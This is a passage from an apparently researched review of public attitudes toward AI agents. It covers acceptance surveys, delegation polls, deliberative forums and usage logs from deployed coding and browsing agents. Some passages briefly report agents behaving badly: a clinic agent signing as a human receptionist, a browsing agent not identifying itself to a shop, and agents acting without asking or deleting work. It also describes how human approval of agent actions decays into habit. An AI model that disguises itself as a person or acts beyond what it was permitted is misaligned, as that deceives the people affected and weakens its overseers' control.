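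5.92 − 0.82 + 0.63 − 0.227 − 0.786 − 0.594 = 4.123

The agent's rating of 4.12 is just above neutral. Suppose the patients learn that the agent signs its messages with a receptionist's name, and the share who call it dishonest rises from 10% to 50%. This lowers the rating by another 2.27 × 0.4, or 0.908, to 3.22, which is well below neutral. Even if every patient then saw a benefit, the rating would recover only to about 3.6.

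The last figure is the least certain, because the benefit term in this equation is not statistically significant. In the equation for personal uses, the term is significant and more than twice as large, at 2.72. Reduced accountability, by contrast, affects the ratings of organisational uses but has almost no effect on those of personal uses. People seem to care more about what they gain when they choose an AI for themselves, and more about who is responsible when an organisation chooses it for them.

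The published ratings allow a comparison with real uses:

| Use | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating staff work schedules | 13% | 83% | 5% | 15% | 37% | 5.71 | 5.70 |
| Handling customer service without human involvement | 22% | 67% | 9% | 25% | 55% | 4.86 | 5.12 |
| Triaging patients in emergency departments | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
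| Hiring without human review | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% | 2.72 | 2.73 |

The predictions are close, but this is not an independent test, because the researchers used these same four ratings to fit the equation.

The second and third rows are relevant to the dispute over whether the clinic's agent does customer service or health care. People rated customer service as acceptable but not triage, and choosing who gets an early appointment resembles triage. A survey can measure how much the description affects people's ratings, but the clinic still has to decide which description is true.

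The equation shows which qualities go together with low ratings, but it can't show what causes those ratings, because the study did not vary an agent's honesty and measure the effect. Uses that seem dishonest may also differ in other ways that people dislike. To test whether disclosure would help, the clinic could randomly assign patients to read one of two descriptions of the agent, identical except that in one the agent says it is software.

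People who had used AI more tended to find its uses more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22, and the most familiar uses were also among the most accepted. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance leads to use, which in turn leads to more acceptance. It is equally possible that people who already like AI use it more, and a survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

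### What people say would change their minds

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about five uses of AI each, either in professional roles such as lawyer or for personal health. Participants said whether each application should be developed and whether they would use it, explained why, and named a condition that would reverse their decision about development.

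About 83% of respondents wanted an AI for IT support, 52% wanted an AI lawyer, and 38% wanted an AI elementary school teacher.

The conditions participants gave fell into three overlapping groups: how well the system works (53.3% of answers), its effect on society (42.3%), and how people use it (31.8%). One participant would accept an AI that interviews applicants for government support if it only screened applications and left the decision to someone else. A deployer could meet that condition without improving the model. Among people who rejected a use, the most common conditions concerned effects on society, which are much harder for a single deployer to change.

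Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind, but the question made this result almost inevitable because participants had to complete a sentence such as "should be developed if...", which assumes that some condition exists. The study therefore gives evidence about which conditions matter to people, but not about how many people would never be persuaded.

Participants generally weighed benefits and drawbacks more often than they appealed to a rule, such as that children need a human teacher. They tended to reject a use when they appealed to a rule, and to want it developed when they weighed benefits and drawbacks. Rules were most common for the AI teacher, the least popular use, where they appeared in 30% of the answers. Mun and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers, after checking its work against human judgements. People may reject a use because of a rule,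 or reject it first and look for a rule afterwards, and the study cannot show which.

In this study, people were more willing to see the health tools developed than to use them, as in Mathur and colleagues' results. For four of the five professional roles, however, they were slightly more willing to use the AI than to see it developed. For example, 43% would use an AI teacher, but only 38% wanted one developed. These differences are small, but they make sense if people object to the effects on society. A parent can think that AI teachers would be bad for the profession and still use one if it exists.

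People's objections can also depend on how much authority the AI has. In one experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that preference for AI over a human averaged 46.9 for checking that others followed moral rules and 34.5 for making the moral decision. Participants who considered the checking role were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives, while those who considered the deciding role were more likely to say that moral decisions need a human. A clinic might therefore meet less resistance to an agent that checks whether receptionists follow the waiting-list rules than to one that decides who should go first.

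### Can better performance win over opponents?

According to Friis and Riley, better AI would overcome most resistance. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict them. It reports that most people who oppose AI would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial, and concludes that their opposition is often moral.

Much of this conflict comes from what the two studies count. Friis and Riley give percentages of all occupations, while the moralisation study gives percentages of opponents and also finds that most participants do not oppose AI. The two results could both be true of the same people. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people oppose AI in each of several jobs, and that 18 of those 30 would never change their minds. Those 18 are 60% of opponents but only 18% of the public, and a majority supports automating each of the jobs.

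Friis and Riley's results are closer to the other study's when calculated in a similar way. Of the occupations that people did not want to automate at first, 60% still lacked support for automation when the AI was better and cheaper. The comparison is loose because this is a percentage of occupations, not people, but the result also suggests that most of the initial resistance remains when performance improves.

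The choice of uses explains some of the remaining difference. According to an earlier version of the moralisation study, most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, three of the four uses it covered, disregarded risks and benefits. Friis and Riley's respondents found it repugnant to automate artists, and therapists and administrative law judges scored nearly as high as clergy. If the moralisation study had included file clerks, it might have found fewer opponents of automating that job, and fewer of them might have disregarded risks and benefits.

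The studies also used different methods. Friis and Riley gave people a new description and recorded a second rating, while opponents in the moralisation study predicted whether benefits would change their view. People may overestimate how firm they would be, or may agree too readily with a hypothetical. Friis and Riley could help settle this by reporting, from their existing data, how many individuals opposed automating each job both times.

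The moralisation study finds that a single general attitude best explains people's views across the four uses, while Eriksson and colleagues find large differences between uses. These findings are compatible because the first concerns differences between people and the second concerns differences between uses. A person who is hostile to AI in general may rate every use low and still rate AI judges lower than AI schedulers.

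The researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, reports that people whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. It also suggests that somebody who gives several weak reasons against AI in a row is probably reacting emotionally rather than reasoning.

The evidence does not support that last step, because people can have a reason for objecting to a use regardless of its benefits. Someone who thinks defendants are owed a human judge need not change their mind just because an AI judge is faster. The paper's first author, the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello, has since accepted that such a position could be reasonable, but asked whether it is reasonable in the case of AI. A survey can identify these objections, but deciding whether the use is acceptable also requires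 examining the reasons for them.

### From a rating to a real agent

All of these studies asked about imagined situations. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation starts and they have more at stake. When respondents are told that the system works, their answers also don't show whether they would accept its errors, which is one of the main things a deployer needs to know. The clinic's agent fails in 5% of tasks, and people who accept a perfect booking agent may not accept one that loses one appointment in twenty.

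Almost all the participants were in the United States. Eriksson and colleagues cite a German study by Brauner and colleagues in which risk and benefit explained nearly all the variation in how people valued 71 AI scenarios, but its participants rated the value of what AI might do, not whether it is acceptable for people to use it that way. Ideas about what is unnatural or dishonest probably differ between cultures, so there is little reason to expect an equation for Japan to have the same numbers.

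Most of the ratings are also about AI in general. Mathur and colleagues asked about "agents", but their definition was broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. Some of the uses Eriksson and colleagues asked about are closer to agents that act on someone's behalf. Automatic grocery orders averaged 5.74, automatic replies to social messages 4.43, and buying and selling stocks without supervision 4.00. None of these descriptions specifies whether the agent asks before it acts, a detail that mattered a lot to the students whose agent emailed a professor.

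A clinic could adapt the method at little cost by asking its patients the same five questions about a full description of its agent, including how often the agent fails and whether anyone checks its work. It would also need to ask people on the waiting list, since they may give very different answers about who benefits.

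## Opinion polls and public deliberation about delegating to agents

Most of the survey studies didn't specify whether the AI asks before it acts. Several opinion polls from 2026 did, and it greatly affected the answers. Few people would let an agent spend money or make a serious decision alone, but more would let it prepare the work and wait for their approval.

All these polls cover an unfamiliar technology. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February about the AI that first came to mind, almost nobody mentioned agents. Respondents asked what they would let an agent do may therefore picture anything from a chatbot to a robot.

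### What people would let AI do alone

In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US citizens what they would let AI do "without human review or oversight". Respondents were most willing to let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase or answer their calls and messages, but only 28% would definitely or probably allow each. Slightly fewer, 25%, would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. Majorities definitely would not let AI fly a plane they were on (65%) or decide whether they got a job (55%).

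Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8% of those who never use it. As with the survey studies, it is unclear whether using AI makes people more willing to delegate to it or whether people who are more willing to delegate use it more.

Negotiation is near the top of the list, which is a little worrying given how badly the four models Microsoft tested as buyers negotiated.

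Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, asked 1,442 Australian adults about personal AI agents in October 2026. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reports that 26% would consider using one, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. The tasks with published figures were:

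| Task, without prior approval | Would allow it |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Reserve a table at a restaurant | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |

Restaurant bookings are easier to cancel than most flights, which may explain much of the difference between the two. Americans were somewhat more willing to use an agent. Of the 1,385 US adults who answered the same questions, 32% would consider using one and 40% would not trust one with any of the ten tasks.

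The Australian results differed most by age, with 38% of people under 30 willing to consider an agent, compared with 12% of those over 55. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports only slight differences by age among 2,500 US adults in March 2026. The two results may not conflict, because the CBS poll asked how comfortable people were with AI doing various things, not whether they would let it act unchecked. CBS respondents were comfortable with AI doing impersonal tasks such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it diagnosing them or doing their taxes.

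In most of these questions, the respondent is in charge of the agent. A patient on the clinic's waiting list is more like a job applicant whose application an AI is assessing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would allow this for parole. Both figures are far below the support that Friis and Riley found for AI that assists human workers in general. Leaving the final decision to a human therefore doesn't make every use of AI popular, at least when the decision is about somebody's job or freedom.

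### How much approval people want

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, so about 58 people rated each of the 45 tasks. Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than tasks involving health or their professional work. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the task while they kept the final say, a preference that a yes-or-no question about delegation would miss.

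People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought automation would take away something fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. Privacy may still matter to people, since someone who worries about how an agent uses their data may express this by rating the agent low on trust.

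Censuswide asked 2,000 UK adults how much control they would give an AI agent, according to the Ukrainian news report *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (InternetUA, 2026). For 27%, the most acceptable arrangement was an AI that prepares an action and waits for approval. Another 23% would let it carry out routine tasks but wanted to approve the more important steps, and 34% would give it no control. The report does not identify who commissioned the poll.

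Having the clinic's agent draft each change for a receptionist to approve would suit the 27%. But the receptionist would have hundreds of drafts to read, and none of these polls measured whether people would still want approval if the person giving it had stopped reading the drafts.

### Who paid, and how they asked

Companies with something to sell pay for many of the polls on agents, and the polls' headlines can seem to contradict one another. ConsumerAffairs (2026) cites a finding from Croud, a marketing agency, that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something even if they didn't approve the individual transaction. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults from SEON, which sells fraud prevention. In that survey, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested.

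Both results could be true of the same people, since people put up with many things that make them uncomfortable. In that case, at least 19% of Americans would let AI buy something without approval and also feel uncomfortable about it using their card. But the marketing agency's question led to a headline about willingness, while the fraud company's led to one about fear.

YouGov has no obvious stake in shopping agents, but its results also vary with the question. In one poll, 42% of Americans were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. In another, which offered degrees of approval, 56% would not let AI shop for them at all and 24% would insist on approving every transaction, which leaves at most 20% who would allow any independent spending. In both polls, somewhat over 40% were open to AI shopping, but in the second, more than half of those people wanted to approve each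 purchase.

That 20% is still far below Croud's 69%. Croud's figure seems to include anyone who would let AI buy anything at all, even if only washing powder, and its respondents trusted AI most with routine purchases. YouGov offered respondents the option of approving every transaction themselves, which may have made caution seem the sensible choice.

Polls about AI agents get more favorable answers when their questions are vaguer. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, from the payments publisher PYMNTS, reports that between 66% and 71% of respondents were interested in using agents for tasks ranging from managing bills to managing health. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a report by the consultancy Accenture with the headline figure that 74% of consumers trust a personal agent more than their best friend, though only one in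 ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The one-in-ten figure is more relevant to a deployer deciding whether its agent may spend money.

Estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. SEON reports that 68% of US adults use them at least once a week. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, gives 8%, from a survey of 7,675 people by Channel V Media, a public relations agency. The gap is too large to come from differences between the samples, so respondents must have understood "agents" differently. SEON's probably counted chatbots or voice assistants. In the Channel V Media survey, 40% would let agents act for them but only 18% called agents a good idea, which suggests that people can be willing to use agents without approving of them.

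### How deliberative polling works

A poll records what people think when they may have spent ten seconds on the question. Deliberative polling, a method that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses under its director, James Fishkin, tries to find out what they would think after learning about the subject and discussing it. The lab's online version works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population in age, education and other respects.
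2. Participants take a survey. They rate each proposal from 0 to 10 or say that they have no opinion.
3. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, which an outside committee has checked.
4. Software assigns them at random to small video discussions. It manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk and intervenes if someone is uncivil.
5. Each group writes and ranks questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in a session for everybody.
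6. Participants take the survey again.

Ideally, a control group takes both surveys without deliberating. If support for a proposal rises by 13 points among the participants and by 4 in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 9 points, and the other 4 probably come from something else, such as the news. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three such events, acknowledges that it could not make this comparison for one of them, which had no control group.

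### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

The lab applied this method to agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were industry partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing approval before finalising an action.

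Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture over standardised ones, but wanted the agent to ask about customs instead of guessing them from location or language. Asking is a useful way for an agent to learn local norms, though it works better for users than for third parties, whom the agent may never get a chance to ask.

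The summaries that Stanford and Meta published alongside the full report describe these results in words, without percentages from before and after deliberation, results for each country or any mention of a control group. They therefore show which views were common but not how much deliberation changed them.

The lab ran a related forum with Meta in the same month, for which detailed figures are available. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, including whether the glasses should record without being told to. This question is narrower than the question of what an agent may do, but both concern permission.

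| What the glasses should do | Support, before → after | Opposition, before → after | Don't know or no answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| Decide what to record, but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| Record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

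After deliberation, opposition to fully independent recording rose by 18 points but support fell by only about 2, so most of the new opposition matches a fall in the number of people who had been undecided or in the middle. For glasses that ask first, support and opposition both rose, and the average rating hardly moved (5.57 before and 5.61 after). The increase in support for asking first mostly reflects people forming an opinion for the first time.

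Many participants objected that constant recording would violate bystanders' privacy, while some supported it for users with disabilities, who might otherwise have to keep granting permission. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. The forum had a control group, but the figures above cover only participants, so they do not by themselves isolate the effect of deliberation.

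Meta's earlier forum on agents, in 2024, was larger. It had nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 people in the control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that most participants valued transparency and consent and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they could not see.

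### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, surveyed more than a thousand people about agents in the sixth round of its international Global Dialogues surveys. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if this made it slower. Among people who use AI daily for work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes very important.

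Eight in ten favored an agent that asks first, but only 46% supported AI glasses that do so, probably because the alternatives differed. Participants in the glasses forum could also support a device that does nothing until told, and 85.5% did. Asking first looks more attractive when the alternative is an agent that acts without asking. A clinic surveying its patients' preferences should therefore include the option of an agent that acts only when told.

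Regions differed mainly in whom people trusted. About one in three respondents in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and they had less confidence in their governments. Europeans tended to trust public institutions more. A safeguard might therefore reassure people in one region but not another, depending on who operates it.

Global Dialogues covers many more countries than the forum, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them. A later round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country, and the Collective Intelligence Project writes that it is not a nationally representative opinion poll. Both exercises found support for agents asking first, but they are not fully independent, because the project also advised the Industry-Wide Forum, helped to vet its briefing materials and supplied survey results to inform it.

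### What deliberation adds

Deliberation is most useful for learning what conditions people attach to their answers. A poll can show that people don't want agents to handle their finances, while the forum showed that many would reconsider if they could approve the final step. Mun and colleagues also asked people for such conditions, but their respondents did not hear other people's arguments or question an expert.

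Deliberation may reduce differences that come from unfamiliarity. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had, but the gaps generally narrowed as both groups moved towards each other (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). Judgements formed this way suit Taebi's method better than first reactions do, because people have had a chance to revise them after hearing objections.

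But participants may also absorb the briefing's point of view. In all ten national samples in Stanford's figures from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States in 2025, the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, though the lab's report attributes this result to the Industry-Wide Forum in one place and to the wearables forum in another. In Turkey, the share who had used AI also rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the 2024 forum, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

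Participants may simply have learned that AI was more useful than they had thought. A control group can show that the forum caused the change, but not whether the briefing was fair. To test that, researchers would have to give similar groups different briefings, including one written by critics of the companies.

### Who sets the questions, and who has to listen

The companies' involvement is the most obvious reason for suspicion. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project announced its partnership, and a reader replied that users already distrusted the organisations it had joined. The organisers were also open about the companies' commercial aims. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's launch statement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, promised that the forum would "improve product market fit" as well as build trust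 and legitimacy.

The organisers say that academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. Such a check guards well against slanted wording but poorly against missing questions. Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether people should use agents at all, so a participant who thought a clinic should not have one would have had to raise this unprompted.

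A deliberation's agenda can come from sources other than companies. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on proposals from a Colorado law about AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States, another 52 from Colorado, and control groups. The law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people and does not address agents, but a similar deliberation could start from a proposed law on agents or from complaints by people affected by agents.

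A simple random sample of 319 people has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect an 18-point change but not to interpret a 2-point one. The true margin after deliberation is probably wider, because people in the same discussion influence one another. Who stays to the end may matter more than sample size. Stanford's Zachary Serban reports that the Indian part of an earlier forum began with a survey of 1,068 people, of whom 570 joined the deliberating and control groups, and that 271 completed the survey after deliberating. People willing to spend hours discussing AI may differ from others of the same age and education.

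The hardest objection to answer is that the companies can ignore the results, and the forum's organisers largely concede this. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and that policymakers should create frameworks that encourage public deliberation. Siu still thinks companies gain from taking part, because teams that decide in isolation miss things that users would notice.

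*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out a plan for using the results, in which public forums are one of three lines of work, alongside open-source tools and an industry group, the Safe AI Agent Consortium, that is writing guidelines for agents. The group's members include Anthropic and most of the forum's partners. But the guidelines are voluntary, and neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's names a product that any company changed because of the forum. Meta's Rob Sherman says only that such forums help inform how the company innovates.

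A company could make a stronger commitment with fairly little effort. Before the next forum, it could name a decision it has not yet made, such as whether its agent may send messages without approval, and promise either to follow the participants' view or to publish its reasons for rejecting it. The public seems to want more than such a promise. TechRound reports that 89% of respondents in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported an independent AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions.

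## What records of deployed agents show

In the polls, many people wanted an agent to check with them before acting. Yet experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without manual approval in more than 40% of their sessions. The two findings are compatible because these users chose the agent, know it well and can test its code before anyone relies on it. Records of use show what people do with an agent in practice, but they cover only the people who adopted it.

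### Studying logs without reading them

The company behind an agent usually has logs of what users asked for and which tools the agent used. Reading them would intrude on users' privacy, and there are far too many for people to read anyway, so companies have AI models read them instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details.
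2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a description.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. When researchers tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. The audit is good evidence that the system protects privacy but not a mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to give for free-text descriptions.

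Discarding small groups protects privacy but also hides rare events. If an agent offended six people in the same unusual way, their conversations would probably never reach an analyst. People who refused the product leave no logs, and third parties appear only when a user or a document mentions them.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these methods on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

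| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

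The approval figure for experienced users comes from people with around 750 sessions, so it leaves out anyone who quit earlier, perhaps because an agent deleted their work. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% could therefore come from cautious people leaving rather than from users becoming more trusting. Following the same people from their first session would separate the two explanations.

The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. This is close to what most people in the polls wanted, although the data don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

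Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these estimates, and the 73% is an upper bound because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Agents that take many small steps count for more in this sample, so an agent that takes few, such as one that books appointments for a clinic, would have little effect on the figures.

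### Approval can become a habit

Manual approval is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the actions that the agent asks permission to take. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, which suggests that they examine plans much more closely than individual actions.

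Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, a decline over the session would be expected if people stopped reading the requests, and a receptionist who approves the clinic agent's drafts could stop reading them too.

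On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. If researchers repeated the autonomy study today, they would probably find many more sessions without manual approval, but much of the increase would come from Anthropic's new default.

### Who uses agents, and for what

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent that can act on websites. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with it. Personal use made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional use 30% and education 16%. The largest topics were productivity and learning, at 57% together, and two subtopics, courses and shopping for goods, accounted for 22%. Adoption was higher in richer and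 better-educated countries and among people in digital or knowledge-intensive work.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a newer study using Perplexity's data, compares the company's search product with Computer, a more autonomous agent. The researchers matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search, and its users were dissatisfied with 55% fewer of their requests. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but users still chose which product to use for each job, and they may have chosen Computer when they expected it to do well.

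Such a figure reflects only users' dissatisfaction. Shopping is one of the main uses of Comet, and Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A purchase could look like a success in Perplexity's logs even if the shop objected to how the agent made it.

Uptake also depends heavily on where people work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex, less than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. Almost all OpenAI staff used it every week. If the model's ability alone determined use, these figures should be similar. OpenAI's staff can use Codex without limits, their employer encourages them to use it, and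 their colleagues share advice.

Logs can also show which users give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The study does not cover what happened after the sessions, including whether anybody used the code from the successful ones.

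### A bank that counted calls

Companies that deploy agents often judge them by a single operational figure. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a bot to answer calls. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bot may have been too limited to count as an agent, but a company could make the same mistake of relying on one figure when evaluating an agent.

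Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then reversed the cuts and apologised. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

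The two accounts of call volumes could both be true if the bot took 2,000 simple calls a week while total demand grew by more than that. Even so, 2,000 calls a week was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls per job, so each call would have had to take most of an hour to fill a full-time week. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

A fall in calls also doesn't show that customers got what they needed, since some may have given up. Information Age reports that the bank had spoken of organising itself to deliver the best "customer experiences and outcomes", which a count of calls doesn't measure. The public dispute was mostly about jobs and workload, so it offers little evidence of what customers thought. The bank admitted misjudging how many staff it needed, which is different from admitting that the bot was a mistake.

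### What open-source projects accept

Maintainers of open-source projects can refuse an agent's work themselves, whereas the bank's staff needed a union and a tribunal to contest its decision. GitHub, which hosts many such projects, keeps a public record. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the maintainers either merge it into the code or close it.

The AIDev dataset collects pull requests by five agents. The first version, from Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, contains 456,535 of them up to June 2025. The version that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe has 932,791, from 116,211 projects. For the first version, the researchers also compared agents with people in popular projects:

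| Contributor | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 70% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

An agent's acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows which pull requests were counted. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out pull requests that were presumably still open, which moves Copilot from last place to ahead of Devin. Other filters have an even larger effect. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an average acceptance rate of 45%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives it 68.0%, after keeping only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with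 permissive licences.

Agents trailed people most clearly on new features, bug fixes and performance improvements. These pull requests date from the agents' first months on the market, and newer data are more mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests, 76.3% of those from agents whose involvement was disclosed, and 87.4% of those from agents whose involvement was not.

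The undisclosed agents' lead reverses when pull requests to the same project are compared. Within a project, undisclosed agents were 4.0 percentage points less likely than humans to have a change merged, and disclosed agents were 10.4 points less likely. This is probably because people use undisclosed agents more in projects that merge almost everything.

The larger penalty for disclosed agents may arise because reviewers mark down work they know an agent did, or because disclosed agents, or the developers who disclose them, differ from the rest. An experiment that randomly varied the label on the same changes could separate these explanations. If the label is the cause, developers have a reason to hide their use of agents, even though participants in the Industry-Wide Forum consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with one.

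### What a merge or a rejection means

The maintainers in METR's study read every change, but a pull request on GitHub may be merged without such a review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. Only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's more popular projects drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. In many of the other cases, developers may have merged their own agents' work.

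Review of agents' pull requests has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. The study identified agents by their accounts, so it may miss those that work through a developer's account.

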